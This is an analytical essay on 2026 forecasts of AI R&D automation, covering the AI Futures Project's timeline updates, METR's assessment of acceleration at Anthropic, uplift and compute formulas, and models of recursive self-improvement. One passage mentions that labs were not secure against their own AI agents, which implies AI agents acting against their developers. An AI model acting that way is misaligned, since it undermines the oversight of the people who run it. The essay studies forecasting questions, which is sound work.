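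The new model was still very sensitive to the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo's settings gave an Automated Coder in 2029 with a shrinking doubling time and in 2034 with a constant one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, reports that the setting for how quickly doublings get easier could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built an alternative model with eight parameters instead of 33. It doesn't use time horizons, and AI never fully automates research in it. It still predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032, which suggests that a date in the early 2030s doesn't require a time horizon that becomes infinite. But Kwa chose the inputs partly from other forecasting models and from asking around, and there was too little automation before 2025 to test the model on past data.

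Three months later, the group reversed direction and moved its dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut Kokotajlo's estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after METR published its new task suite and results for several new models. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

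The change in doubling time mattered much more than the change in target. With a constant doubling time, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would take 75 months to grow from 27 minutes to three years at the old rate, and 55 months at the new one. Lowering the target to one year shortens the wait by only six more months. The full model also includes research speed-ups, so the actual shift was smaller, as the table of medians for the Automated Coder shows.

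| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

### Extrapolating uplift

By August 2026 the group had lost some confidence in time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate the uplift that AI gives software engineers at the leading companies.

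Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Useless AI gives an uplift of 1x, so subtracting 1 leaves only the part that comes from AI, as in Lifland's intended formula for research speed. If *d* is the doubling time of that part, the wait for an Automated Coder is

$$d \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{uplift needed}-1}{\text{present uplift}-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20x. The quantity that doubles is the uplift minus 1, so it must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Each of the other rows changes one of these inputs.

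| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.6 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | April 2030 |

The required uplift affects the forecast much less than the required time horizon did. The full AI Futures Model sets it at 32x, and using that figure adds less than four months to the forecast. The starting uplift matters far more, especially near 1x. The difference between 1.04x and 1.2x shifts the date by almost a year, though engineers would barely notice it.

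The best evidence on the starting value comes from METR's experiments with software developers. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. That is an uplift of 0.84x, and the formula can't produce a date from it because uplift minus 1 is negative.

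The two lowest values in the table come from METR's February 2026 follow-up. Lifland and colleagues report that METR found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x but considered these figures too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The figures were also six months old by August. If the count starts in February instead, an uplift of 1.2x gives a date of November 2028.

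Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between these results and higher estimates. Ryan Greenblatt privately put the uplift for AI research work as a whole at 1.7x, and Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4x in an internal survey in April 2026. The survey deserves less weight than the experiments, because the developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. But Anthropic's staff had newer models and do the kind of work the forecast is about.

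The doubling time depends on the same kind of survey. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because the newest model in the comparison, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. The doubling time is still right if employees always exaggerate the benefit by the same proportion, but it is too short if they have become more enthusiastic. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

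Kwa's model offers a rough check. It assumes that AI does its share *f* of the work in negligible time, so uplift is 1/(1 − *f*). An uplift of 2x means that AI does half the work, and 20x means 95%. Uplift minus 1 equals *f*/(1 − *f*), and if effective compute grows exponentially, so does this ratio under METR's S-curve for *f*. With Kwa's inputs for early 2026, including 13-fold yearly growth in effective compute, the ratio doubles every 5 to 14 months. Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end of that range, though Kwa's figures cover all AI research, not only coding. With a nine-month doubling time, going from 2x to 20x would take 38 months, compared with 21 months at Kokotajlo's rate.

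The full model combines the uplift method with two others, one based on time horizons and one on AI companies' revenue. The group found it encouraging that all three gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's inputs. He says he chose the inputs without calculating the results first, but he made every guess with the same general expectations, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. His co-authors used the same methods but had medians more than a year later, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. All three forecasters assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make the real dates later.

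### Grading the scenario

The August update also compared *AI 2027* with actual events, and Lifland and colleagues concluded that progress was running at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, OpenBrain gets its superhuman coder 23 months after publication. At 90% of that pace, this would take just under 26 months, until May 2027, and at 70% it would take 33 months, until around the start of 2028. Lifland and colleagues themselves calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, the less demanding Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

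AI 2027 predicted early 2026 well, in a section titled "Coding Automation". It also placed Chinese companies about six months behind the American leader. The Epoch Capabilities Index showed a gap of about four months, though the group suspects the real gap was larger.

AI 2027 was less accurate on politics and security. By mid-2026 in the story, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority, but the group saw no sign of this. In the story, OpenBrain is also secure by then against professional criminals and disloyal employees. The group doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached that level, because they were not yet secure against their own AI agents. The largest numerical error was predicting that the public would care more about AI, since the survey the group was tracking showed no increase at all.

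The group's response to that last error shows the problem with forecasters grading their own predictions. Its members wondered whether they had picked a bad survey, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year earlier. A reader objected that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it. Kokotajlo also suggested that the item should perhaps not count towards the pace of progress, because public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. His argument is reasonable, but he made it after the prediction had failed, and leaving the item out would raise the grade.

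Other choices also affected the grade. In April the group had put the pace at roughly 65%. Before the August grading, it removed the old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, and it didn't grade the leading Chinese company's computing power because it had too little data. The group says the result also depends on which measures it includes and how it averages them. None of this implies bad faith, and the group published its misses along with its successes. But the grade also affects the next forecast, because Kokotajlo moved his median a month earlier in response to it. An outside grader using measures fixed in April 2025 would have provided a more independent check.

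An average pace can also hide which parts of the scenario are late. Uplift, or AI's contribution to research, was well behind the other measures of AI progress, partly because the group now believes it overestimated uplift at the scenario's start. In the scenario, uplift makes progress accelerate in 2027. If it is growing more slowly than the other measures, the later stages will be delayed by more than the average implies.

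## Whether progress has sped up: Epoch's index and METR's study of Anthropic

The later stages of *AI 2027* depend on AI speeding up AI research. If this has begun, models should be improving faster than they used to. METR's time horizon is a poor way to check, because most of its tasks are now too easy for the best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can measure more capable models, and in November 2026 METR used Anthropic's version of it to estimate how much the company's progress had sped up.

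### How the index puts models and tests on one scale

The ECI combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay from spring 2026. Few models have taken all of them, and 60% on an easy benchmark means less than 60% on a hard one. The statistical method, from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore estimates an ability *C* for every model and a difficulty *D* for every benchmark at the same time. It assumes that

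$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same benchmark still get comparable numbers, as long as other models took both.

Here is an example with two imaginary benchmarks, each with *a* at 0.1.

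| Model's ability | Score at difficulty 130 | Score at difficulty 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 12% |
| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 160 | 95% | 73% |

Each row adds ten points of ability. Gains on the easier benchmark shrink as scores approach 100%, while gains on the harder one are still large. The index can therefore keep rising after scores on individual benchmarks stop rising, as long as Epoch AI keeps adding harder ones.

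Epoch set the scale of its index by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between the two. dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. So a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

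### The speed-up of 2024 and the record of November 2026

Epoch found that the best score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. Todd dates the change to early that year, while Epoch's September 2026 analysis measures the faster trend from September 2024 and gives a rate of about 14 points a year. If that is double the earlier rate, a 20-point gain used to take almost three years and now takes about 17 months.

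Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which was about two months older. At the trend of 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take more than four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within days. Two models above the trend are too few to establish a faster one, and an earlier case shows that such a reading can be mistaken.

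When Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, Anthropic's own version of the index (the AECI) showed about six months of progress in two months. Outsiders put Mythos at about 161 on Epoch's scale, which was on trend. Todd suggested that Anthropic's index might contain more coding and agentic tasks, and Epoch's more mathematics. But a commenter on the essay pointed out that Ramez Naam had produced the 161 estimate by converting Anthropic's scores. Anthropic had also anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its numbers too high. Whether Mythos was four months ahead of trend or on trend therefore depended on how the same data were converted.

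### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used much better data. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

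The data included scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees got access to them. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to those models, and that Anthropic could decline requests for data. Halfway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

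METR controlled the conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

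METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and its team was not unanimous. Some experts had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

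According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not reached two. In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators, though none of the published measurements is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

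### What the factor of 1.9 depends on

The main public evidence is Anthropic's index. In METR's main analysis, scores rose about 29 points a year after October 2025, 1.9 times the earlier rate of 15. The table shows other results and how long a 20-point gain would take, assuming an earlier rate of 15 points a year in every case.

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period | Time to gain 20 points |
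|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 1x | 16 months |
| Lowest result under other assumptions | 1.1x | 15 months |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x | 11 months |
| Earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7x | 9 months |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x | 8 months |
| Highest result under other assumptions | 2.9x | 6 months |

METR's 95% interval for the main analysis is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty. On the imaginary benchmarks above, raising a score from 50% to 55% takes two points of ability, and raising it from 90% to 95% takes more than seven. A differently shaped curve would change how much ability those last few percent represent. This choice matters most for the newest models, because they are close to full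 marks on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. According to METR, most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the index alone is consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to a near tripling.

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that some of the later rise was catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including the competitors' models distorts the figure.

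A single jump can also look like a steeper trend. Suppose a company's models improve by 15 points a year, but halfway through the year it introduces a much larger type of model, and that model and every later one score six points higher as a result. A straight line fitted to the year's scores has a slope of 24 points a year, 1.6 times the true rate, although progress before and after the jump is no faster than usual.

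Mythos Preview could have caused such a jump. It cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times as large. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* warned that the gain might be temporary if Anthropic had used an unusual amount of compute on the model. Mowshowitz argues that a jump with an unchanged slope can explain the public models, but not the internal ones that followed. When dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times assuming the new model took ten weeks to affect research. These are rough fits to a handful of points, made with the help of an AI model, but they suggest that a jump accounts for only part of the 1.9.

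In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger Nostalgebraist questions the cause of the speed-up rather than its size. The 2024 acceleration was mostly in OpenAI's models, and it made them the frontier for a while. Anthropic's models showed no change that year but roughly doubled their pace in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar factor, and the frontier is not moving at four times its original speed. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier.

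This explanation requires only one cause, rather than the two in the usual story, and it would also explain why the acceleration shrinks when other companies' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, but that doesn't fully rule out this explanation, because Anthropic could have shifted compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. METR saw separate figures for different kinds of training, so it could have noticed such a shift, but the public can't check. A late gain from reinforcement learning would leave Anthropic on a steeper straight line, whereas AI that speeds up research could keep making the line steeper.

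### How much of the acceleration METR credits to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace of progress has doubled, this would mean that AI alone raised it to 1.8 times the old pace. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration since then to AI.

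The published interviews are mixed on AI's role. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation identified only as a "redacted non-AI factor". METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, which suggests that it has so far mainly sped up people's work.

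By Cotra's arithmetic, AI would have to speed up researchers a great deal to double the pace of progress this way. Better algorithms and more training compute both raise effective compute. If the two contributed equally and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms contributed two thirds, 2.5 times would be enough. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and compute for experiments. Suppose those two matter equally and compute for experiments stays on its old path. Making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour, because the labour needed rises with the square of the speedup. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's guess for the necessary uplift is about 10x.

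A 10x uplift in this sense means every researcher gets ten days of working time for each day that passes. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, calls this serial labour acceleration. It is worth far more than having ten times as many employees, who would have to coordinate and often duplicate one another's work.

Cotra's figure resembles the result of informal polls at Anthropic, in which staff used emoji reactions to say how much the best internal model sped up their work. The average in October 2026 was 12x, which METR treats as very loose evidence. Other measurements give reasons for caution:

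- Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) inferred from it that coding agents alone gave researchers an uplift of more than 2x, but others at METR disagreed.
- In a survey of AI use that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as much value from the work.

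### Compute for experiments and the price of losing AI

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments, so it would be odd if Anthropic had seen a dramatic rise in productivity and not done so.

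The size of this effect follows from Greenblatt's formula for software progress, which combines labour and research compute. Counting algorithms as two thirds of all progress reproduces Tadepalli's results:

$$\text{overall speed} = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,L^{0.55}E^{0.45}$$

Here *L* is the uplift to labour and *E* is compute for experiments, relative to its trend. If *E* is 2 and AI gives no uplift, progress is 1.24 times as fast. The next table uses the formula to show how much labour uplift each overall speed-up would need.

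| Overall speed-up | Uplift needed with *E* on trend | Uplift needed with *E* at twice the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 2.4x | 1.3x |
| 2x | 5.3x | 3.0x |
| 3x | 12x | 7.1x |

The necessary uplift ranges from 1.3x to 12x, the figure from Anthropic's polls, and the published evidence is consistent with most of that range. The formula doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find, which would raise these figures, or for faster hiring, which would lower them.

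In a follow-up, Tadepalli assumed that Anthropic had increased compute for experiments in proportion to AI's uplift. On that assumption, 55% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI comes from labour and 45% from compute, so AI's share of the total acceleration falls from 80% to 44%. That is probably too low if chips were scarce, because every extra experiment would have taken compute away from training or from paying customers. And if Anthropic ran more experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still the underlying cause. But this kind of speed-up can continue only if the company can keep getting more compute.

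The available spending figures don't show how much compute went to experiments. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, finds that spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That increase could have paid for many more experiments, but the total includes the cost of serving customers, and steady fourfold annual growth is not in itself an acceleration. Anthropic has begun to report how it allocates compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The same figures for 2025 would show whether experiments got a larger share.

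Tadepalli also objects that the reported uplift has implausible consequences. Tadepalli had earlier calculated that a 7x uplift would make AI progress about 1.6 times as fast, but now doubts the 7x. Under Greenblatt's formula, losing such an uplift would hurt as much as losing 91% of the compute for experiments, because 7 to the power of 0.55/0.45 is about 11, and losing 91% leaves roughly an eleventh. Tadepalli's figures also imply that making everyone seven times as fast is worth having 7², or 49, times as many researchers. Anthropic should then prefer dismissing 48 out of every 49 researchers, or 98%, to giving up its best AI. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject that trade.

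OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind. By Tadepalli's account, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Keeping 70% of the compute or 60% of the staff, and applying the same exponents as before, gives two estimates of the uplift:

$$\left(\frac{1}{0.7}\right)^{0.45/0.55} \approx 1.34 \qquad\qquad \left(\frac{1}{0.6}\right)^{1/2} \approx 1.29$$

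Both are about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%.

This is a clever check on the polls, because it makes a person who casually reports being 12 times as fast consider what that speed is worth. But the survey compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, so it left out GPT-5.2's own contribution. If that was 1.5x, the full uplift would be almost 2x. The omission matters less for METR's question, which concerns the change since October 2025. More importantly, OpenAI's staff use different models from Anthropic's staff, and few people can reliably estimate what they would achieve with 30% less compute. Tadepalli also expects the true uplift to be slightly higher than the survey implies.

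Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, largely accepts METR's result and argues that it counts against the most extreme view of compute as a bottleneck, that extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. The result doesn't test the milder view that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. Anyone who doubts AI's role also has to explain the faster progress another way, either by research effort yielding more than it used to or by much faster growth in inputs such as hiring and experimental compute.

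*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year. METR was not confident of this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

### Evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates the share of research tasks that the company's agents finish unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, that share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

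The share of tasks completed has doubled, but research as a whole may have sped up far less. People still have to find which finished tasks contain failures, and the tasks that agents can't do may be the ones that delay a project. Cost could also become a limit. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. dprkay estimates from an earlier OpenAI chart that a 90th-percentile researcher's use doubled to $7,500 a day in five weeks that summer. dprkay thinks only a few more doublings are affordable, even if the true cost is a tenth of the list price.

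In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

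Tadepalli regards DeepMind's recent success as evidence against the importance of AI uplift. Six months earlier, DeepMind's public models were far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and it largely caught up without showing the acceleration that METR describes at Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI may still have a larger lead in unreleased models, which weakens the comparison. Tadepalli concedes this but argues that even a narrower public gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-improving AI has secured the leaders' advantage.

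DeepMind's account has since become less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. Things may have changed since October, or he may have been using the term more loosely. The October finding included measurements, so it deserves more weight until DeepMind publishes newer ones.

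## The forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project brought its forecast dates forward again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. A company has an SAR, roughly, once it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI, which matches or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028.

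Both predictions assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI progress. The group wants companies and governments to agree to such a slowdown, and if they do, a later arrival of superhuman AI researchers would not count against the forecast.

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, had put the chance of an SAR before 2029 at 50%. The main reason for the change was METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The increase over the old pace is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7:

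$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

Lifland and colleagues therefore estimate that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Researchers would have to work about 3.7 times as fast to speed up overall progress by 1.7x, according to Ryan Greenblatt's formula for software progress, if algorithms account for two thirds of overall progress. If they worked only 1.7 times as fast, overall progress would speed up by about 1.2x.

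The group also compared the figure with *AI 2027*. The scenario mostly described algorithmic progress, so the group used a model to reproduce its overall trend. The reproduction reached 1.7x in about April 2027, which puts Anthropic five months ahead, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In August the group had thought AI's contribution to research was well behind the scenario.

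The public evidence for 1.7x is thin. 凤凰网 reports that the AI Futures Project itself says a published graph supports the 1.9x overall speedup, but outsiders mostly have to take AI's 80% share of it on trust. If Karthik Tadepalli is right that extra computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration, and AI's share is 44%, the same calculation gives 1.4x. If overall progress sped up by only 1.3x, the low end of what METR would find unsurprising, an 80% share gives 1.24x.

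### Six methods and the evidence they share

The update uses several methods to forecast the SAR.

| Method | Main input | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | METR's estimates | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research judgement | Recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift gained per point on the ECI | Speed-up from AI, with or without staff reports | July or December 2027 |
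| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Anthropic's classification of its own work | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Assumption that a software intelligence explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending labour uplift exponentially | Staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

Five of the six dates fall in 2027, but they are much weaker evidence than five independent estimates would be, because the methods overlap. The extrapolation of research judgement is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and the group used the filtered simulations to decide which settings for it were plausible. Two of the methods use staff reports. Almost all the recent data come from Anthropic, so if the company's index overstates its progress, or its staff overstate their productivity, several dates will be too early.

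The earliest date is also weak because it treats METR's estimate as a known fact. To get that date, the group ran its existing model many times with different settings and discarded every run that didn't show a 1.7x speed-up in November. If METR's result were instead ten times as likely when the true speed-up was at least 1.7x as when it was lower, the group's initial 4% probability of such a speed-up would rise to 29%, and the discarded runs would still deserve most of the weight. Even if the 4% was a mistake, as the group can fairly argue, the remaining runs come from the same model that produced it, and Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about what was wrong with that model. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the predicted dates became later, because the remaining runs had slower growth.

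The result of the method that tracks automation can depend heavily on the choice of curve. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the share of its AI research and development that its AI "leads" rose from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August. A straight line through 1% and 26% reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-curve through the same points reaches 95% in March 2027. The group's own extrapolation falls between these dates. However, leading a project may require less than replacing everyone who works on it.

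With the simplest settings, extrapolating the trend in AI's research judgement puts the SAR's arrival in July 2027, about eight months after the forecast was made. This method doesn't assume that progress will accelerate further. If progress slowed to its earlier pace, the same improvement would take about 15 months, and the SAR would arrive in early 2028. The early date therefore depends less on the recent acceleration than on how close the judgement of today's AI already is to that of a top research team.

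The filtered simulations suggest that it is fairly close. In the median simulation, AI already had the judgement of a median researcher in September 2026. But Lifland and colleagues inferred that level from METR's speed-up rather than measuring it.

METR's other findings suggest a larger gap, because AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training at Anthropic. A company's researchers must also decide which problems are worth studying, often months before they can tell whether they chose well.

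### When acceleration compounds

On 6 November, four days before the group's update, Cotra published the extrapolation in which AI reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She had not worked on METR's study or seen the unredacted version.

An example with invented numbers shows how a doubled pace could lead to such an early date. At twice the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes six months. If the pace then doubles after each year's worth, the next takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and the total never exceeds 12 months, however many years' worth are added. If the pace rises by only 25% after each year's worth, ten years' worth takes about 27 months. If the pace stays at double, ten years' worth takes five years.

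Doubling the pace of research uses up the easy ideas sooner, while, as Cotra points out, the human workforce still grows at about its old rate. Even maintaining the doubled pace therefore requires more and more help from AI. A constant 10x uplift would speed up progress only temporarily, because research would keep getting harder. The acceleration compounds only if better AI adds research labour quickly enough to more than offset the growing difficulty.

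Economists have a simple way to express this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which two METR researchers wrote with seven other economists, goes through a series of models of AI speeding up AI research, as METR (2026) explains in a July note. A basic version says that software improves at the rate

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,L^{\lambda}S^{-\beta}$$

Here *S* is the quality of AI software, measured by how much it can do with a fixed amount of computing power, *L* is research labour and *c* is a constant. A higher λ means extra labour helps more, and a higher β means ideas more quickly become harder to find.

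Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *S*. Substituting *S* for *L*, and writing *r* for λ/β, gives

$$\text{growth rate} \propto S^{\lambda-\beta} = S^{\beta(r-1)}$$

If *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive and each improvement speeds up the next. If *r* is below 1, growth slows even though AI does all the work. At exactly 1, growth is exponential.

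If β is 0.5, an *r* of 1.2 gives an exponent of 0.1, so each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07. An *r* of 0.8 gives an exponent of −0.1, so each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7%. In the next table, the first doubling takes three months in every row.

| *r* | Time for a 1,000-fold improvement | Time for a million-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 10 months | 10 months |
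| 1.2 | 22 months | 34 months |
| 1.0 | 30 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 42 months | 125 months |

A 7% change per doubling is too small to notice at first, but over 20 doublings it makes the difference between taking less than three years and taking more than ten.

The table also shows that Cotra's extrapolation requires more acceleration than an *r* of 1.2 or 2 would produce alone. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year, a year's progress is about 1.6 doublings. That raises the pace by 12% if *r* is 1.2 and by about 73% if *r* is 2, which is less than the doubling in the 12-month example. The pace could still double for a while because AI's share of the research is rising, as it apparently has at Anthropic. But that source of acceleration ends when AI does all the research, after which only *r* and the supply of chips matter. METR's study measured the effect of AI's rising share,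 so it provides little evidence about *r*.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Forecasters can estimate *r* from periods in which software improved at a steady rate. During such periods, as in the compute-slowdown model, λ/β is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of the research input, which here is labour, both on a logarithmic scale.

The value of *r* therefore depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If research labour grew 2.5-fold a year, for example, the 2.1-fold annual improvement in algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues calculated would give an *r* of 0.8. Epoch AI's threefold estimate would give 1.2, and the sixfold estimate of Ho and colleagues would give 2.0. The estimate a forecaster accepts therefore partly determines whether they predict an intelligence explosion.

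Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the comparison in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort. They found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, so *r* is probably above 1. If so, the first AI that could fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better AI within months on the same chips. In later work, Davidson used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, centred on 1.2.

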